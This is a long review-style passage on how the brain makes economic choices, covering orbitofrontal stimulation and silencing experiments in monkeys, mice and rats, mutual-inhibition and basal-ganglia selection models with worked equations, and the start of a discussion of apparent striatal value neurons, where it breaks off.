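*Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices* (Shi, 2021) describes two ways around this problem, which Ballesta, Shi, Conen and Padoa-Schioppa first published in 2020. One uses range adaptation and the later correction for it that Rustichini and colleagues inferred. With both in place, the same few extra spikes should represent more value in the cells whose juice has the wider range.

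For example, suppose one drop of A is worth three drops of B, A's values run from 0 to 9 (in drops of B) and B's from 0 to 6. If the current raises the firing of both groups by a tenth of their firing range, it adds 0.9 to each offer of A and 0.6 to each offer of B. One drop of A, now worth 3.9, matches 3.3 drops of B, so the relative value rises from 3 to 3.3. If A's values instead run from 0 to 3 and B's from 0 to 10, the additions are 0.3 and 1, and the relative value falls to 2.3. In general, the change in relative value is

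δρ = (δr / Δr) · (ΔV_A − ΔV_B) / u_B

where δr is the added firing, Δr is the cells' range of firing, ΔV_A and ΔV_B are the two value ranges and u_B is the value of one drop of B. The same current should favour A in some sessions and B in others, depending only on the ranges.

The researchers tested this in 97 sessions with two monkeys. In about half the trials, they passed 50 microamperes through the electrode for the one second that both offers were on the screen. The curve tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range, and its steepness did not change systematically. The shift correlated with the difference between the ranges at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so this difference accounts for roughly 28% and 8% of the variation in the shift between sessions. Differences in how well the current excited the cells probably explain some of the rest. But few explanations other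 than value signals driving the choice would predict that the direction of the shift depends on the ranges.

The current must have excited every type of cell near the electrode, but offer value cells best explain the bias toward the juice with the wider range, because they adapt to each juice's range separately. Choice identity cells do not adapt to the range of values, and chosen value cells adapt to the larger of the two ranges, whichever juice it belongs to, so exciting either group should not favour the juice with the wider range. Many neurons in the region belong to none of the three groups, but to produce this bias they would also have to adapt to each juice's range separately.

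The juice with the wider range was usually also the one the monkey chose more often in that session, with a correlation of at least 0.71. The result would therefore look much the same if the current merely confused the monkey and it fell back on its usual choice. To separate the two factors, the researchers picked out 31 sessions in which the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly. The bias remained in these sessions and was larger than in the full set. Response times also fit the idea that the current added value. The monkeys normally responded faster when the offer they chose was worth more, and the current made them faster still.

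The other method separated the offers in time. The monkey saw one offer for half a second, then a blank screen for half a second, then the other offer. Currents of 100 μA or more during the first offer biased choices towards the second, and the same currents during the second offer biased choices towards the first. So a strong current seems to reduce the value of the offer on the screen, whereas a moderate one increases it. Shi suggests that strong currents may override some cells' natural firing. For example, if the current overrides a fifth of the offer value cells while an offer worth 6 is on the screen, the remaining cells convey only 4.8 of that value. The overridden cells add equally to both sides of the comparison, so the monkey chooses an alternative worth 5.

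Strong current also flattened the curve when applied during the second offer, but not during the first. The monkey can't compare the offers until it sees the second, so this was a first hint that the current had disturbed the comparison.

### Is the comparison in the orbitofrontal cortex?

In the *Peer Review File* for the 2020 paper, one referee questioned this hint because strong currents can excite nerve fibres that merely pass through a region. The flattening might then come from a disturbance somewhere else. The researchers replied that silencing the region in mice, using a method that does not act on passing fibres, also flattened choices.

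The same referee argued that the bias counted against a comparison in the orbitofrontal cortex. To compare the offers while the second is on the screen, the region must represent both values at once. The current should then affect both about equally, and the bias should shrink or disappear. But the bias was at least as strong as during the first offer. The researchers replied that offer value cells stop firing for the first offer after it disappears. Its value is instead reflected in how active the choice identity cells are just before the second offer arrives. If so, the current need not affect the two values equally, and the comparison could still take place in the orbitofrontal cortex, although the first value may be held in memory elsewhere.

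In a later study, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, the same laboratory tried to settle the matter with much weaker currents (5 to 15 μA) that should not spread beyond the region. The researchers stimulated two monkeys during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. Neither kind of stimulation systematically changed the relative value. Stimulation during the second offer reduced the steepness, but stimulation during the first did not reduce it significantly.

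A flatter curve could come from noisier values, a noisier comparison or interference with the eye movement that reports the choice. If the current did not affect the values or the movement, it must have disturbed the comparison.

Noisier values are a serious alternative explanation. In the vision experiments, researchers attribute the extra variability under strong currents to noisier inputs, because the current spread to neurons that preferred other directions of motion. Shi also found that, without stimulation, monkeys choose less consistently when offers come one after the other than when they come together, and that weaker offer value signals explain part of the difference.

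The main reason to think that the weak current left the values intact is that it significantly flattened the choice curve only when it accompanied the second offer. The monkey has to value both offers, so noise in valuation should flatten the curve whichever offer the current accompanies. This is a good argument, but it assumes that noise in the first value does as much harm as noise in the second. The monkey has to remember the first value across a half-second gap, and if storing it smooths out part of the noise, the current would have less effect during the first offer even if it disturbed valuation just as much. A significant effect during one offer and a non-significant effect during the other is also weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them. The researchers did run extra sessions with the current during the first offer, so that a missing effect there would not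 just reflect a lack of data.

The weak current produced no bias linked to the value ranges and no clear bias towards either offer. This shows that the values stayed the same on average, but they could still have been noisier, because random errors that cancel out over many trials flatten the choice curve without shifting it.

To rule out an effect on the movement, the researchers rely on the absence of spatial signals in the monkey's orbitofrontal cortex and on the weakness of the current. Both points are reasonable because the offers appeared one at a time in the centre of the screen, although Johnston and colleagues did find some sensitivity to location in their gambling task. Response times did not change either, but this adds little evidence. The researchers had told the referees that they expected strong currents to have no effect on response times in the same kind of task, because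 the monkey had to wait at least a second after the second offer appeared before it could respond.

The results also weaken some alternative explanations. The current did not make the monkeys abandon more trials, as it might have if they had lost interest. Nor did it make them more likely to favour one side of the screen or to repeat their previous choice of juice, side or order.

Oddly, the flattening appeared at 5 to 15 μA, was absent at 25 and 50 μA, and returned at 125 μA. The researchers speculate that very weak currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons, which have lower thresholds, and so upset a balance between excitation and inhibition that the comparison needs. Moderate currents would excite both kinds of cell and preserve the balance. This may be right, but the researchers devised the explanation after seeing a pattern that few people would have predicted.

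A disturbed comparison still seems the best explanation of the weak-current result. The monkeys probably did not accept or reject each offer in turn, as a satisficer would, because current during the first offer should then also have affected their choices, and it did not. The researchers acknowledge that their study does not show how many other regions take part in the comparison.

### Switching regions off in mice and rats

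Unlike stimulation, inactivation tests whether the animal can still choose when a region is silent. Experimenters usually use optogenetics, giving neurons a light-sensitive protein and then controlling them with light delivered through an optical fibre.

*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which mice chose between water and sugar water, with odours indicating the type and amount of each. In seven mice, the experimenters used light to excite inhibitory neurons in the lateral orbital area, which shut down the cells around them. This area is probably the rodent counterpart of the region studied in monkeys. The curve relating choices to the amounts offered became flatter in every mouse. Its midpoint also moved, but in different directions in different sessions. Part of this movement may simply result from the flattening,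 because the midpoint of a flatter curve is harder to locate.

When the area was off, the mice did not choose at random, and most relied more on habits, such as favouring one side or repeating (sometimes avoiding) their last choice. They seem to have fallen back on these cruder methods because they had lost their usual way of deciding. The weak current in monkeys did not have this effect. Light alone had no effect in three mice that lacked the protein. The experimenters could not completely rule out that they had disturbed the sense of smell, which the mice needed to identify the offers. The area may be needed for valuing, for comparing or for both, and a flatter curve with an erratic midpoint does not show which of these failed.

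Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, came closer to separating the two. Their rats saw two striped patterns side by side on a screen. The orientation of the stripes indicated blackcurrant or lemon flavour, and the size usually indicated the amount. After two seconds, the rat chose a pattern by poking its nose into a port on that side. On randomly chosen trials, the experimenters silenced one of four brain regions from when the patterns appeared until the rat left to respond.

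| Region or connection silenced | Rats | Choice curve | Flavour preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 12 | Flatter | Disrupted |
| Dorsomedial striatum | 6 | Flatter | Intact |
| Prelimbic cortex | 7 | Unchanged | Intact |
| Mediodorsal thalamus | 6 | Unchanged | Intact |
| Orbitofrontal connection to the striatum | 7 | Flatter | Intact |
| Orbitofrontal connection to the thalamus | 6 | Unchanged | Intact |

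Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted rats' preferences between two flavours, measured as the difference in drops at which a rat was indifferent between them. A rat's preference during silencing no longer correlated with its preference on normal trials. Silencing also flattened the choice curve, which makes the preference harder to measure, as in the mice. But silencing the dorsomedial striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions that lead to rewards, flattened the curve too and left the preferences recognisable, so flatness alone is unlikely to explain the disruption.

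By the shift-and-flattening test, silencing the striatum looks like damage to the comparison, or to a step after it, while the relative worth of the flavours survives. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex disturbs both. The experimenters also silenced only the fibres from the orbitofrontal cortex to the striatum, without silencing the orbitofrontal cells themselves. The rats kept their flavour preferences but became worse at choosing the larger reward. Something that the orbitofrontal cortex sends to the striatum therefore matters for the choice, and preferences between flavours must also reach behaviour by another route.

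A flat curve could also mean that the rats no longer knew how much each pattern was worth. To test this, Gore and colleagues gave the same animals a task without a choice, in which one pattern appeared and the rat had only one port to poke. Rats normally respond faster when the pattern signals more reward, and they still did with either the orbitofrontal cortex or the striatum silenced. They could evidently see the pattern, remember what it meant and move. But in the choice task, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex impaired their choices even when one side offered three drops of blackcurrant and the other offered nothing.

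This control is worth copying, but a rat with only one port doesn't have to compare values or work out which side the reward is on. This matters for the trials with three drops against nothing, which take hardly any comparison to get right. The deficit might lie partly in linking a value to a side. Recordings from the same two regions fit that possibility, as most of the activity was related to the reward offered on the left, the reward on the right and the side the rat would choose.

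The recordings also suggest which region leads. The researchers trained a classifier to predict, moment by moment, the side a rat would choose. On trials in which the rat took the larger reward, the signal in the orbitofrontal cortex led the one in the striatum by 24 milliseconds on average, while on the other trials it lagged by 45 milliseconds. The difference between the two kinds of trial was significant, but the lead was about as large as its standard error (23 milliseconds), so the evidence for the order of the regions comes mostly from that difference. The researchers also counted every choice of the smaller reward as an error, although a rat that takes two drops of its favourite flavour over three of the other may have chosen what it wanted.

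### Animals that choose normally without it

Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory twice got the opposite result in rats, using a task closely modelled on the one used with monkeys. In 2017 it reported that silencing the lateral orbitofrontal cortex left the rats' choices intact. Human brain imaging more often finds value signals in the medial part, so the laboratory silenced that part next. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) reported that this also left choices intact.

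Six rats chose between flavoured food pellets in varying numbers, and the experimenters turned the light on in half the trials. In control sessions they blocked the optical cable so that no light reached the brain. The midpoint of the choice curve averaged 1.65 pellets whether or not the light was on (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 1.74). The spread of the curve, the inverse of its steepness, changed by about 1% from roughly 0.83 (confidence interval 0.76 to 0.91). Halving the steepness would have doubled the spread to about 1.7, so these results rule out an effect of the size in the worked example. The rats' preferences across sets of three flavours also remained transitive.

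The light does seem to have silenced neurons, so a failed inactivation probably doesn't explain this null result. In slices taken from three of the rats, light suppressed the neurons' firing. The other rats pressed a lever for pellets in a task where each pellet required more presses than the last, and they gave up sooner when the region was silenced. In the 2017 experiment, the inactivation stopped rats from adjusting to a food's loss of value, even though it did not affect their choices.

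Gardner and colleagues conclude that several circuits can support this kind of choice in parallel, which is compatible with much of the monkey evidence. If two circuits each compare values, exciting one can bias the decision, but when it is silenced the other can still produce a choice. Their results do, however, contradict the stronger claim that every economic choice requires the orbitofrontal cortex.

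Permanent damage to the region in monkeys also impairs choices that depend on value. Most of this evidence comes from the devaluation task, which *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes. Monkeys learn that some objects hide one food and some another. They eat one of the foods until they want no more of it, and then choose between pairs of objects. Healthy monkeys avoid the objects that go with that food. In *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task*, monkeys with orbital lesions learned which objects to pick at least as fast as healthy ones (11 sessions on average against 19, not a significant difference), but they were worse at avoiding the devalued food.

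A referee of the 2020 stimulation paper raised this problem in the *Peer Review File*, citing a 2011 lesion study by Peter Rudebeck and Elisabeth Murray among others. Some reward-guided learning survives orbitofrontal lesions, the referee wrote, so the region may contribute to choice without being critical for it. But these experiments are only indirect evidence about the two-juice task. A monkey that always finds food under the same object can learn what to do without comparing anything, and the experimenters did not vary the amounts to obtain a choice curve. The devaluation deficit does show that the region matters when a value has just changed, which is when a stored list of choices would give the wrong answer.

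### Why the results disagree

One reply to the null results is that they come from practised animals. Gardner and colleagues themselves suggest that orbitofrontal areas matter most when choices are new or change quickly. Their rats retrained for about five weeks after surgery and met the same pellet pair on three consecutive days. Gore and colleagues trained their rats on single patterns and showed them pairs only in the choice sessions, to keep them from forming habits for particular combinations. They also cite a 2020 paper from Schoenbaum's laboratory. According to its title, the lateral orbitofrontal cortex is needed for "initial, but not established, economic choice".

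This explains a lot, and it fits the idea that a memorised list can replace comparison once the menus are familiar, but it can't be the whole explanation. The mice in Kuwabara and colleagues' experiment chose between the same two drinks throughout, after at least five days of practice with the full task, and inactivation still made their choices depend less on the offers. Novelty also wears off quickly in the rats' task, which had 15 combinations and up to 600 trials in a session, so each combination could appear up to 40 times.

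Another reply, from Kuwabara and colleagues, is that all the rats in the 2017 experiment did the choice test first and the devaluation test later. The light-sensitive protein takes time to build up, so the inactivation may have been too weak during the choice test but strong enough by the devaluation test, which served as the control. They add that exciting inhibitory neurons often silences a region more completely than using the protein the rats received. These are fair criticisms of the 2017 study, but they apply less well to the medial study, because its tests began seven to eight weeks after the injections and no effect emerged over the following two months.

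Rats appear on both sides of the dispute, so species differences don't readily explain it. Species differences matter more when someone uses the rodent results to support the monkey results. In mice and rats, the region represents offers largely by which side they are on, so silencing it might interfere with the choice of a movement. The elimination argument for monkeys depended on excluding that possibility, so it doesn't apply to rodents as it stands.

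The orbitofrontal cortex also has distinct parts. Gore and colleagues targeted the ventrolateral part and caution that others may behave differently. Such differences could explain the null result in the medial part, but they hardly explain the conflict between the 2017 study and the mouse study, which both targeted the lateral part.

Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015), in *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, temporarily inactivated one of two neighbouring areas in monkeys, area 13 at the back of the region or area 11 at the front, at different stages of the devaluation task. The monkeys needed area 13 only while they were eating their fill of one food, as its value changed, and area 11 only when they later made their choice. The two juice stimulation studies targeted a zone labelled 13/11, so their electrodes may have excited cells in both areas.

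## How do neural circuits settle on one option?

The brain can represent the values of two offers at once, but an animal can usually act on only one of them. Modellers have developed two main designs for how the brain selects one option. In one, the groups of neurons that represent the options suppress each other. In the other, each option sends a signal to a central switch, which blocks every action until one signal is strong enough. Most work on the second design places the switch in the basal ganglia, a cluster of structures deep in the brain. Their main input area is the striatum, which Gore and colleagues silenced in rats.

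### Two groups that suppress each other

*Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits* (Wang, 2002) simulated the first design with a network of spiking neurons. The task was perceptual rather than economic. A monkey watches moving dots, only some of which drift in the same direction, and reports that direction with an eye movement. In the network, one group of excitatory neurons received the evidence for leftward motion and another received the evidence for rightward motion. The neurons in each group excited one another, and both groups excited a shared pool of inhibitory neurons, which suppressed both groups. The more active group excited itself more strongly, which helped it withstand this inhibition, so a small lead tended to grow.

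Two equations are enough to show the principle:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, I₁ − w·x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, I₂ − w·x₁)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the activities of the two groups, I₁ and I₂ are their inputs, and w is how strongly each group suppresses the other. Without input, activity fades. This version replaces the shared pool with direct suppression and leaves out the excitation within each group. *A recurrent network mechanism of time integration in perceptual decisions* (2006) also reduces Wang's network to two variables, but keeps the slow excitation.

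Suppose the offers are worth 1.0 and 0.9 and both groups start silent. If w is 0.5, the activities settle at 0.73 and 0.53. The gap has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, but both groups are still active, so the circuit has not chosen. If w is 2, the activities change as follows, with time in units of the groups' response time.

| Time | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
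| 1 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Final state | 1.00 | 0 |

At first both groups become more active, because neither suppresses the other strongly enough to stop it. While both still receive some net input, the lead d = x₁ − x₂ changes at the rate (w − 1)·d + 0.1. When w is below 1, the lead levels off. When w is above 1, the lead grows faster and faster. At about time 1.3, group 1 reaches 0.45, and its suppression of group 2 (2 × 0.45 = 0.9) cancels group 2's entire input. Group 2's activity then fades away, which makes this a winner-take-all competition.

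The circuit can settle on the worse offer. With w at 2, it can also rest at 0 and 0.9, and it will end up there if group 2 has a large enough head start, which random fluctuations can supply. When the dots had no overall direction, Wang's network chose each side in about half of 1,000 trials.

Most of this randomness came from inside the network. When Wang removed the random variation from the two inputs, the share of dots that had to move together for 82% correct choices barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.9%. In the terms used for the choice curve, nearly all the variance came from the comparison rather than the quantities compared. This is partly because the model assumes that its neurons also receive a lot of random background input. Still, the result shows that choices can be inconsistent even when the values a circuit receives are steady.

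### Chosen value as a by-product

With strong suppression, the two final activities add up to 1.0 + 0 = 1.0, which is the larger input. If the offers are worth 1.5 and 0.9, the sum is 1.5. If the weaker group wins by accident in the original example, the sum is 0.9, which is the value of the chosen offer rather than the better one. The summed activity therefore equals the chosen value, although no part of the circuit is dedicated to calculating it. Any neuron that receives equal input from both groups would carry this signal.

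The two groups' summed activity depends only on the total value of the two offers until group 1 cuts off group 2's input. With w at 0.5, that cutoff never happens, and the sum settles at (1.0 + 0.9)/1.5 = 1.27. A circuit in which it does happen should shift from signalling both values to signalling the chosen one. *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons* found this shift in neurons recorded during choices between gambles, though researchers dispute whether some striatal value signals actually represent value.

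Aldo Rustichini and Camillo Padoa-Schioppa adapted Wang's network to economic choice in 2015. Offer value cells supplied the inputs, and choice identity cells formed the two competing groups. The activity of the inhibitory neurons turned out to resemble that of chosen value cells. The result is attractive because it accounts for all three groups found in the orbitofrontal cortex with a circuit designed to model judgments about moving dots. Battista (2025) objects that the model relies on strong assumptions about the circuit, which may not reflect how varied real neurons are. The model also has no obvious role for the many orbitofrontal neurons that respond to several variables.

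The activity of the competing groups can also stop reflecting value once they have settled. In Wang's network, excitation within each group kept the winner active for seconds after the dots vanished. The winner fired at about 20 spikes per second and the loser at about 3, however strong the evidence had been. At that stage the groups signal choice identity, and their summed activity doesn't vary with value. While the dots were still visible, the winner's activity depended on its input. At higher motion strengths, it was lower on error trials, when the winning group had the weaker evidence.

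With w at 0.5 in these equations, group 1 settles at 0.73 when the alternative is worth 0.9, but at 1.0 when the alternative is worth 0.4. Its activity therefore depends on the menu even though its own offer has not changed. If offer value cells are menu-invariant, meaning their activity does not depend on the alternative, as Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found, they must supply input to the competing groups rather than belong to them.

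### Signs of mutual inhibition in the brain

In *Economic Decisions through Circuit Inhibition*, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) compared choices between juices offered together with choices between juices offered one after the other. Similar groups of orbitofrontal neurons took part in both. The results suggested that each offer value indirectly inhibits the cells that signal the opposite choice, which is roughly what Wang's design requires.

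Another possible sign of value comparison is a neuron that responds to the two offers in opposite directions. *Correlates of decisional dynamics in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* tested for this when the second offer appeared. Across neurons, the effects of the two values on firing correlated at −0.30, so a cell that fired more for a better first offer tended to fire less for a better second one. Such cells in effect subtract one value from the other. But a region that receives the result of a subtraction made elsewhere would show the same pattern, and earlier recordings from this region during juice choices had found no clear offer value signals.

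Shen, Louie and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making*, review many brain areas with winner-take-all activity, in which firing for the chosen option rises and firing for the others falls. In several of these areas, neurons first represent the values and only later the choice. The usual winner-take-all models explain this poorly because their competition begins as soon as the inputs arrive. Shen and colleagues add neurons that inhibit the inhibitory neurons when a signal arrives from outside the circuit. Their model holds a graded representation of the options until that signal arrives and then selects one. In the two equations, this would be roughly like keeping w at 0.5 while the animal looks at the offers and raising it to 2 when it is time to decide.

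Some animals seem to choose differently. *Mutual inclusivity improves decision-making by smoothing out choice's competitive edge* gives starlings as an example. Monteiro and colleagues proposed that starlings choose by a race between options, which corresponds to setting w to zero and taking whichever group reaches a threshold first.

### A switch that blocks every action by default

Mutual inhibition requires many connections when there are many competitors in different parts of the brain. Ten actions that each suppress the other nine directly need 90 connections, but only 20 if each action has one connection into a central switch and one out. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, proposed that the basal ganglia evolved as such a switch, to settle conflicts over limited motor and cognitive resources.

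The same three researchers turned the proposal into a circuit model in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001). The output nuclei of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the regions that carry out movements, so no movement happens by default. The circuit selects an action by no longer inhibiting it. Each possible action has its own channel through the basal ganglia, and the strength of the signal requesting that action is called its salience.

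A request acts through the striatum to inhibit the output neurons of its own channel, which frees that action. It also acts through the subthalamic nucleus, which receives the same requests, to excite the output neurons of all channels, which holds every action back. A strong request can overcome this excitation in its own channel while holding the other actions back further.

In a simplified version, the output of channel i is

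y_i = max(0, 0.2 + 0.4·Σs − s_i)

where s_i is the salience of that request and Σs is the total over all requests. The 0.2 is the resting output, the second term is the diffuse excitation and the last is the focused inhibition. An action begins to get through when its output falls below 0.2.

| Requests | Output 1 | Output 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | Both actions blocked |
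| 0.6 and 0 | 0 | 0.44 | Action 1 free, action 2 blocked harder |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | Action 1 free, action 2 blocked |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Both partly free |

The request of 0.4 fails against 0.6, though it would succeed alone. Its share of the total is too small, because y_i falls below 0.2 only when s_i exceeds 40% of Σs. In the last row, each request has half the total, so both actions get through in part, which is a problem if the animal can't do both at once. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a channel is open as 1 − (output / resting output), so each action here is 1 − 0.12/0.2 = 40% open.

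The full model has ways to avoid such ties. Its later versions include loops through the thalamus, a relay between the basal ganglia and the cortex. Once an action begins to win, its loop strengthens the request that started it. This also helps an animal finish what it is doing when a rival action becomes slightly more urgent.

### Keeping the switch in balance

The simplified switch fails to select any option when there are too many requests. Suppose two more requests of 0.4 join those of 0.6 and 0.4. The total is now 1.8, the diffuse excitation is 0.72, and the output of the strongest channel is 0.2 + 0.72 − 0.6 = 0.32. No request gets through, even though the best option is as good as before.

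In the 2001 model, a control pathway through another part of the basal ganglia, the external globus pallidus, prevents this. The subthalamic nucleus excites the external globus pallidus, which inhibits it in return, so more excitation leads to more inhibition. If the pathway holds the diffuse excitation in the example at 0.4, its level with two requests, the strongest channel's output falls to 0 and the other three stay at 0.2. In the model, this pathway regulates the competition, whereas anatomists had traditionally described the route through the external globus pallidus as a brake on movement, opposed to a direct route that permits it.

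Dopamine adjusts the same balance. It makes the striatal cells of the direct route more responsive to requests and the cells that feed the control pathway less responsive. If extra dopamine makes the focused inhibition 25% stronger, requests of 0.6 and 0.4 give outputs of 0 and 0.10, so the losing action is half open. If a dopamine shortage makes that inhibition 40% weaker, the same requests give outputs of 0.24 and 0.36, and neither action begins.

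The 2024 study tested this in a small wheeled robot that searched for foil-covered cylinders, picked them up and carried them to lit corners. With little simulated dopamine, the robot slowed down, and at the lowest levels it could not start moving. Stronger requests partly restored movement. With too much dopamine, the robot mixed parts of losing actions into its movements and sometimes switched between actions more often. The slowness loosely resembles that of Parkinson's disease, in which patients lack dopamine.

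### The link to optimal statistical testing

Besides preventing two actions at once, the diffuse excitation may help determine when to stop collecting evidence that arrives gradually. The simplest rule is to act when the evidence for any option reaches a fixed level, but this ignores the evidence for the other options. With two options, the fastest way on average to reach a given accuracy is to track the difference between their evidence totals and stop when it is large enough.

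Bogacz and Gurney (2007), in *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, showed that the anatomy of the basal ganglia suits an extension of this test to many options. The test calculates the probability that each option is the right one and acts when any probability exceeds a threshold. If y_i here stands for the scaled evidence for option i, the negative logarithm of its probability is

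OUT_i = −y_i + ln Σ exp(y_k)

The first term is specific to each option and lowers that option's output, like the focused inhibition from the striatum. The second term sums over all options and raises every output, like the diffuse excitation. The circuit selects an option when that option's output falls far enough.

Suppose the evidence is 3 for one option and 1 for another. The output for the first option is 0.13, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. If the evidence for the second option is 2.5 instead, the output is 0.47 and the probability is 62%. A chooser that waits for 85% certainty acts in the first case and keeps collecting evidence in the second. A simple race would treat the two cases alike, because the leading option has 3 in both.

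Bogacz and Gurney simulated decisions between ten options with an error rate of 1%. A version of their model with simplified pallidal neurons took 607 milliseconds on average, or 545 after tuning, compared with 628 for a network with mutual inhibition and 676 for a race model. The theory also predicts that subthalamic neurons fire in proportion to the exponential of their input, which is unusual for neurons. An exponential fits published measurements from these cells well. This is decent support because the theory came from anatomy, not from those measurements. However, the fit had two free parameters for each cell, and many rising curves look exponential over a limited range.

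The two designs can work together. If inhibition in the cortex subtracts the same amount from the evidence for every option, the outputs do not change. For example, the first output is still 0.13 when the evidence is 2 and 0 instead of 3 and 1. The cortex could therefore begin the competition and the basal ganglia could finish it without losing speed.

The proof of optimality doesn't fully apply to choices between juices, because it assumes that one option has a higher average than the rest and that the rest are all equal. Among juices worth 6, 4 and 3, choosing the second-best loses less value than choosing the worst, but the test counts both as errors. The proof also doesn't explain where the numbers come from. Bogacz and Gurney restrict the account to well-practised tasks, in which the animal already knows which response goes with which stimulus.

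### Do the basal ganglia really select?

Some of the best evidence that the striatum helps select actions comes from stimulating its two kinds of cell in rodents. *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* (Gurney, Humphries and Redgrave, 2015) recounts that exciting cells of the direct pathway starts or increases movement, while exciting cells of the control pathway stops or prevents it. Yet both kinds become active just before an animal performs an action, which is hard to explain if they are simply "go" and "stop" cells. This fits the selection model better, because in simulations the model chose best when the control-pathway cells were also somewhat active.

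Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020), in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, fitted a model only to the anatomy of the monkey's basal ganglia and their activity at rest, rather than building it to select actions. It selected them anyway, even though more than 80% of striatal cells in monkeys send connections into both of the routes that many theories treat as separate. When the researchers disrupted parts of the circuit, they found that selection depended on the combination of focused inhibition and diffuse excitation, and on inhibition within the striatum. The result shows that such a circuit can select between competing requests, but not whether the brain uses it that way.

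Robert Turner and Michel Desmurget argued in *Basal ganglia contributions to motor control* (2010) that the basal ganglia mostly do not select movements. They reviewed experiments that recorded from or inactivated the basal ganglia's main output region for limb movements. They thought the results were hard to reconcile with a role in selection, but supported a role in learning and in setting the vigour of movements, meaning how fast and forcefully an animal moves given what it stands to gain. The stimulation results also fit this view, since a strong enough change in vigour would start or stop a movement.

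David Thura and Paul Cisek tested this more directly in *The Basal Ganglia Do Not Select Reach Targets but Control the Urgency of Commitment* (2017). Their monkeys watched evidence build up for one of two targets and could commit to a target at any time. Activity in motor areas of the cortex reflected the deliberation. Activity in the globus pallidus reflected a growing urgency to decide, and reflected the chosen target only around the time the monkey committed to it. These results fit better with the cortex comparing the options while the basal ganglia determine how long the comparison may go on. They are hard to reconcile with the basal ganglia acting as a switch that weighs the requests throughout.

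Some models take a position in between. Lo (2006) modelled cortex, basal ganglia and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to control eye movements, as a single system. Activity builds up in the cortex, and neurons further along detect when it crosses a threshold. In *Emergent structured transition from variation to repetition in a biologically-plausible model* (Shah and Gurney, 2014), the basal ganglia make some movement plans in the cortex easier to excite and others harder, so the outcome depends on both the plans and this bias. The same circuit can also both learn and select, because dopamine can change the strength of the connections from cortex to striatum after a reward, and the altered connections then affect which option is selected next time.

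When Gore and colleagues silenced the dorsomedial striatum, their rats still responded, which suggests that this region is not the only one that can release an action. Silencing it also flattened the rats' choice curves, which a role in vigour alone would not explain. Other parts of the striatum may have released the movements, while the dorsomedial striatum normally helped to choose between them.

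### What happens when the competing connections are cut

The two designs predict different failures, which are easy to calculate using the worked examples. The offers in the mutual inhibition example are again worth 1.0 and 0.9, and the requests in the basal ganglia example are 0.6 and 0.4.

| Connection removed | Resulting activity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual inhibition | Groups at 1.0 and 0.9 | Both options stay active |
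| Diffuse excitation from the subthalamic nucleus | Outputs at 0 and 0 | Both actions get through |
| Focused inhibition from the striatum | Outputs at 0.6 and 0.6 | Neither action gets through |

Without mutual inhibition, each group's activity tracks its own input accurately, so an experimenter could read the two values more easily. The chosen-value signal disappears, because the sum is now 1.9 whichever option the animal takes. This is roughly what happened to the networks that Battista and colleagues ablated, which kept the values but could not choose. But an animal or network might still choose well if a later stage can distinguish 1.0 from 0.9. Intact choices after removing these connections would show only that they were not the sole place where the values were compared.

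In the basal ganglia model, either cut leaves the requests intact but changes how many actions get through. An ablation can therefore be evidence of a switch whether it freezes the agent or makes it attempt two actions at once. The thalamic loops complicate this because they let the outcome feed back and alter the requests.

None of these tests shows that the competing signals are values. The groups of neurons in Wang's model compete over the direction of moving dots, and anyone who mistook the evidence for value would read their summed activity as a chosen-value signal. In Bogacz and Gurney's account, the inputs are evidence about which response is correct. The robot's requests were sums of sensory signals and drives resembling hunger and fear, with hand-tuned weights and a bonus for an action already under way. *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues,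 2006) describes salience as an action's propensity for selection, and the selector works the same way whatever determines that propensity.

A memorised list of choices could also drive either circuit. If an agent has learned to take A when offered 1A or 2B, the list could send an input of 1 to the group for A and 0 to the group for B, and A would win without the agent having valued either option. The inputs look more like values if they follow the agent's exchange rate. If a monkey values one drop of A as much as three drops of B, those two offers should drive their groups equally hard. Doubling both offers should double both inputs and leave the choice just as difficult.

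## When is an apparent value signal something else?

Experimenters usually call a neuron a value neuron because its firing correlates with a value they inferred from the animal's choices, but other things can produce the same correlation. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed how easily this happens in the striatum, where many researchers believed they had found neurons that encode action values.

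### The standard regression

In the usual experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which sometimes earns a reward. The reward probabilities stay fixed for a block of trials and then change without warning, so the animal has to keep learning. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulated version had four blocks. In two of them, action 1 earned a reward half the time, while action 2 did so 10% of the time in one block and 90% in the other. In the remaining two blocks, the actions swapped roles.

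The experimenter assumes that the value Q of the chosen action moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward R, which is 1 or 0:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

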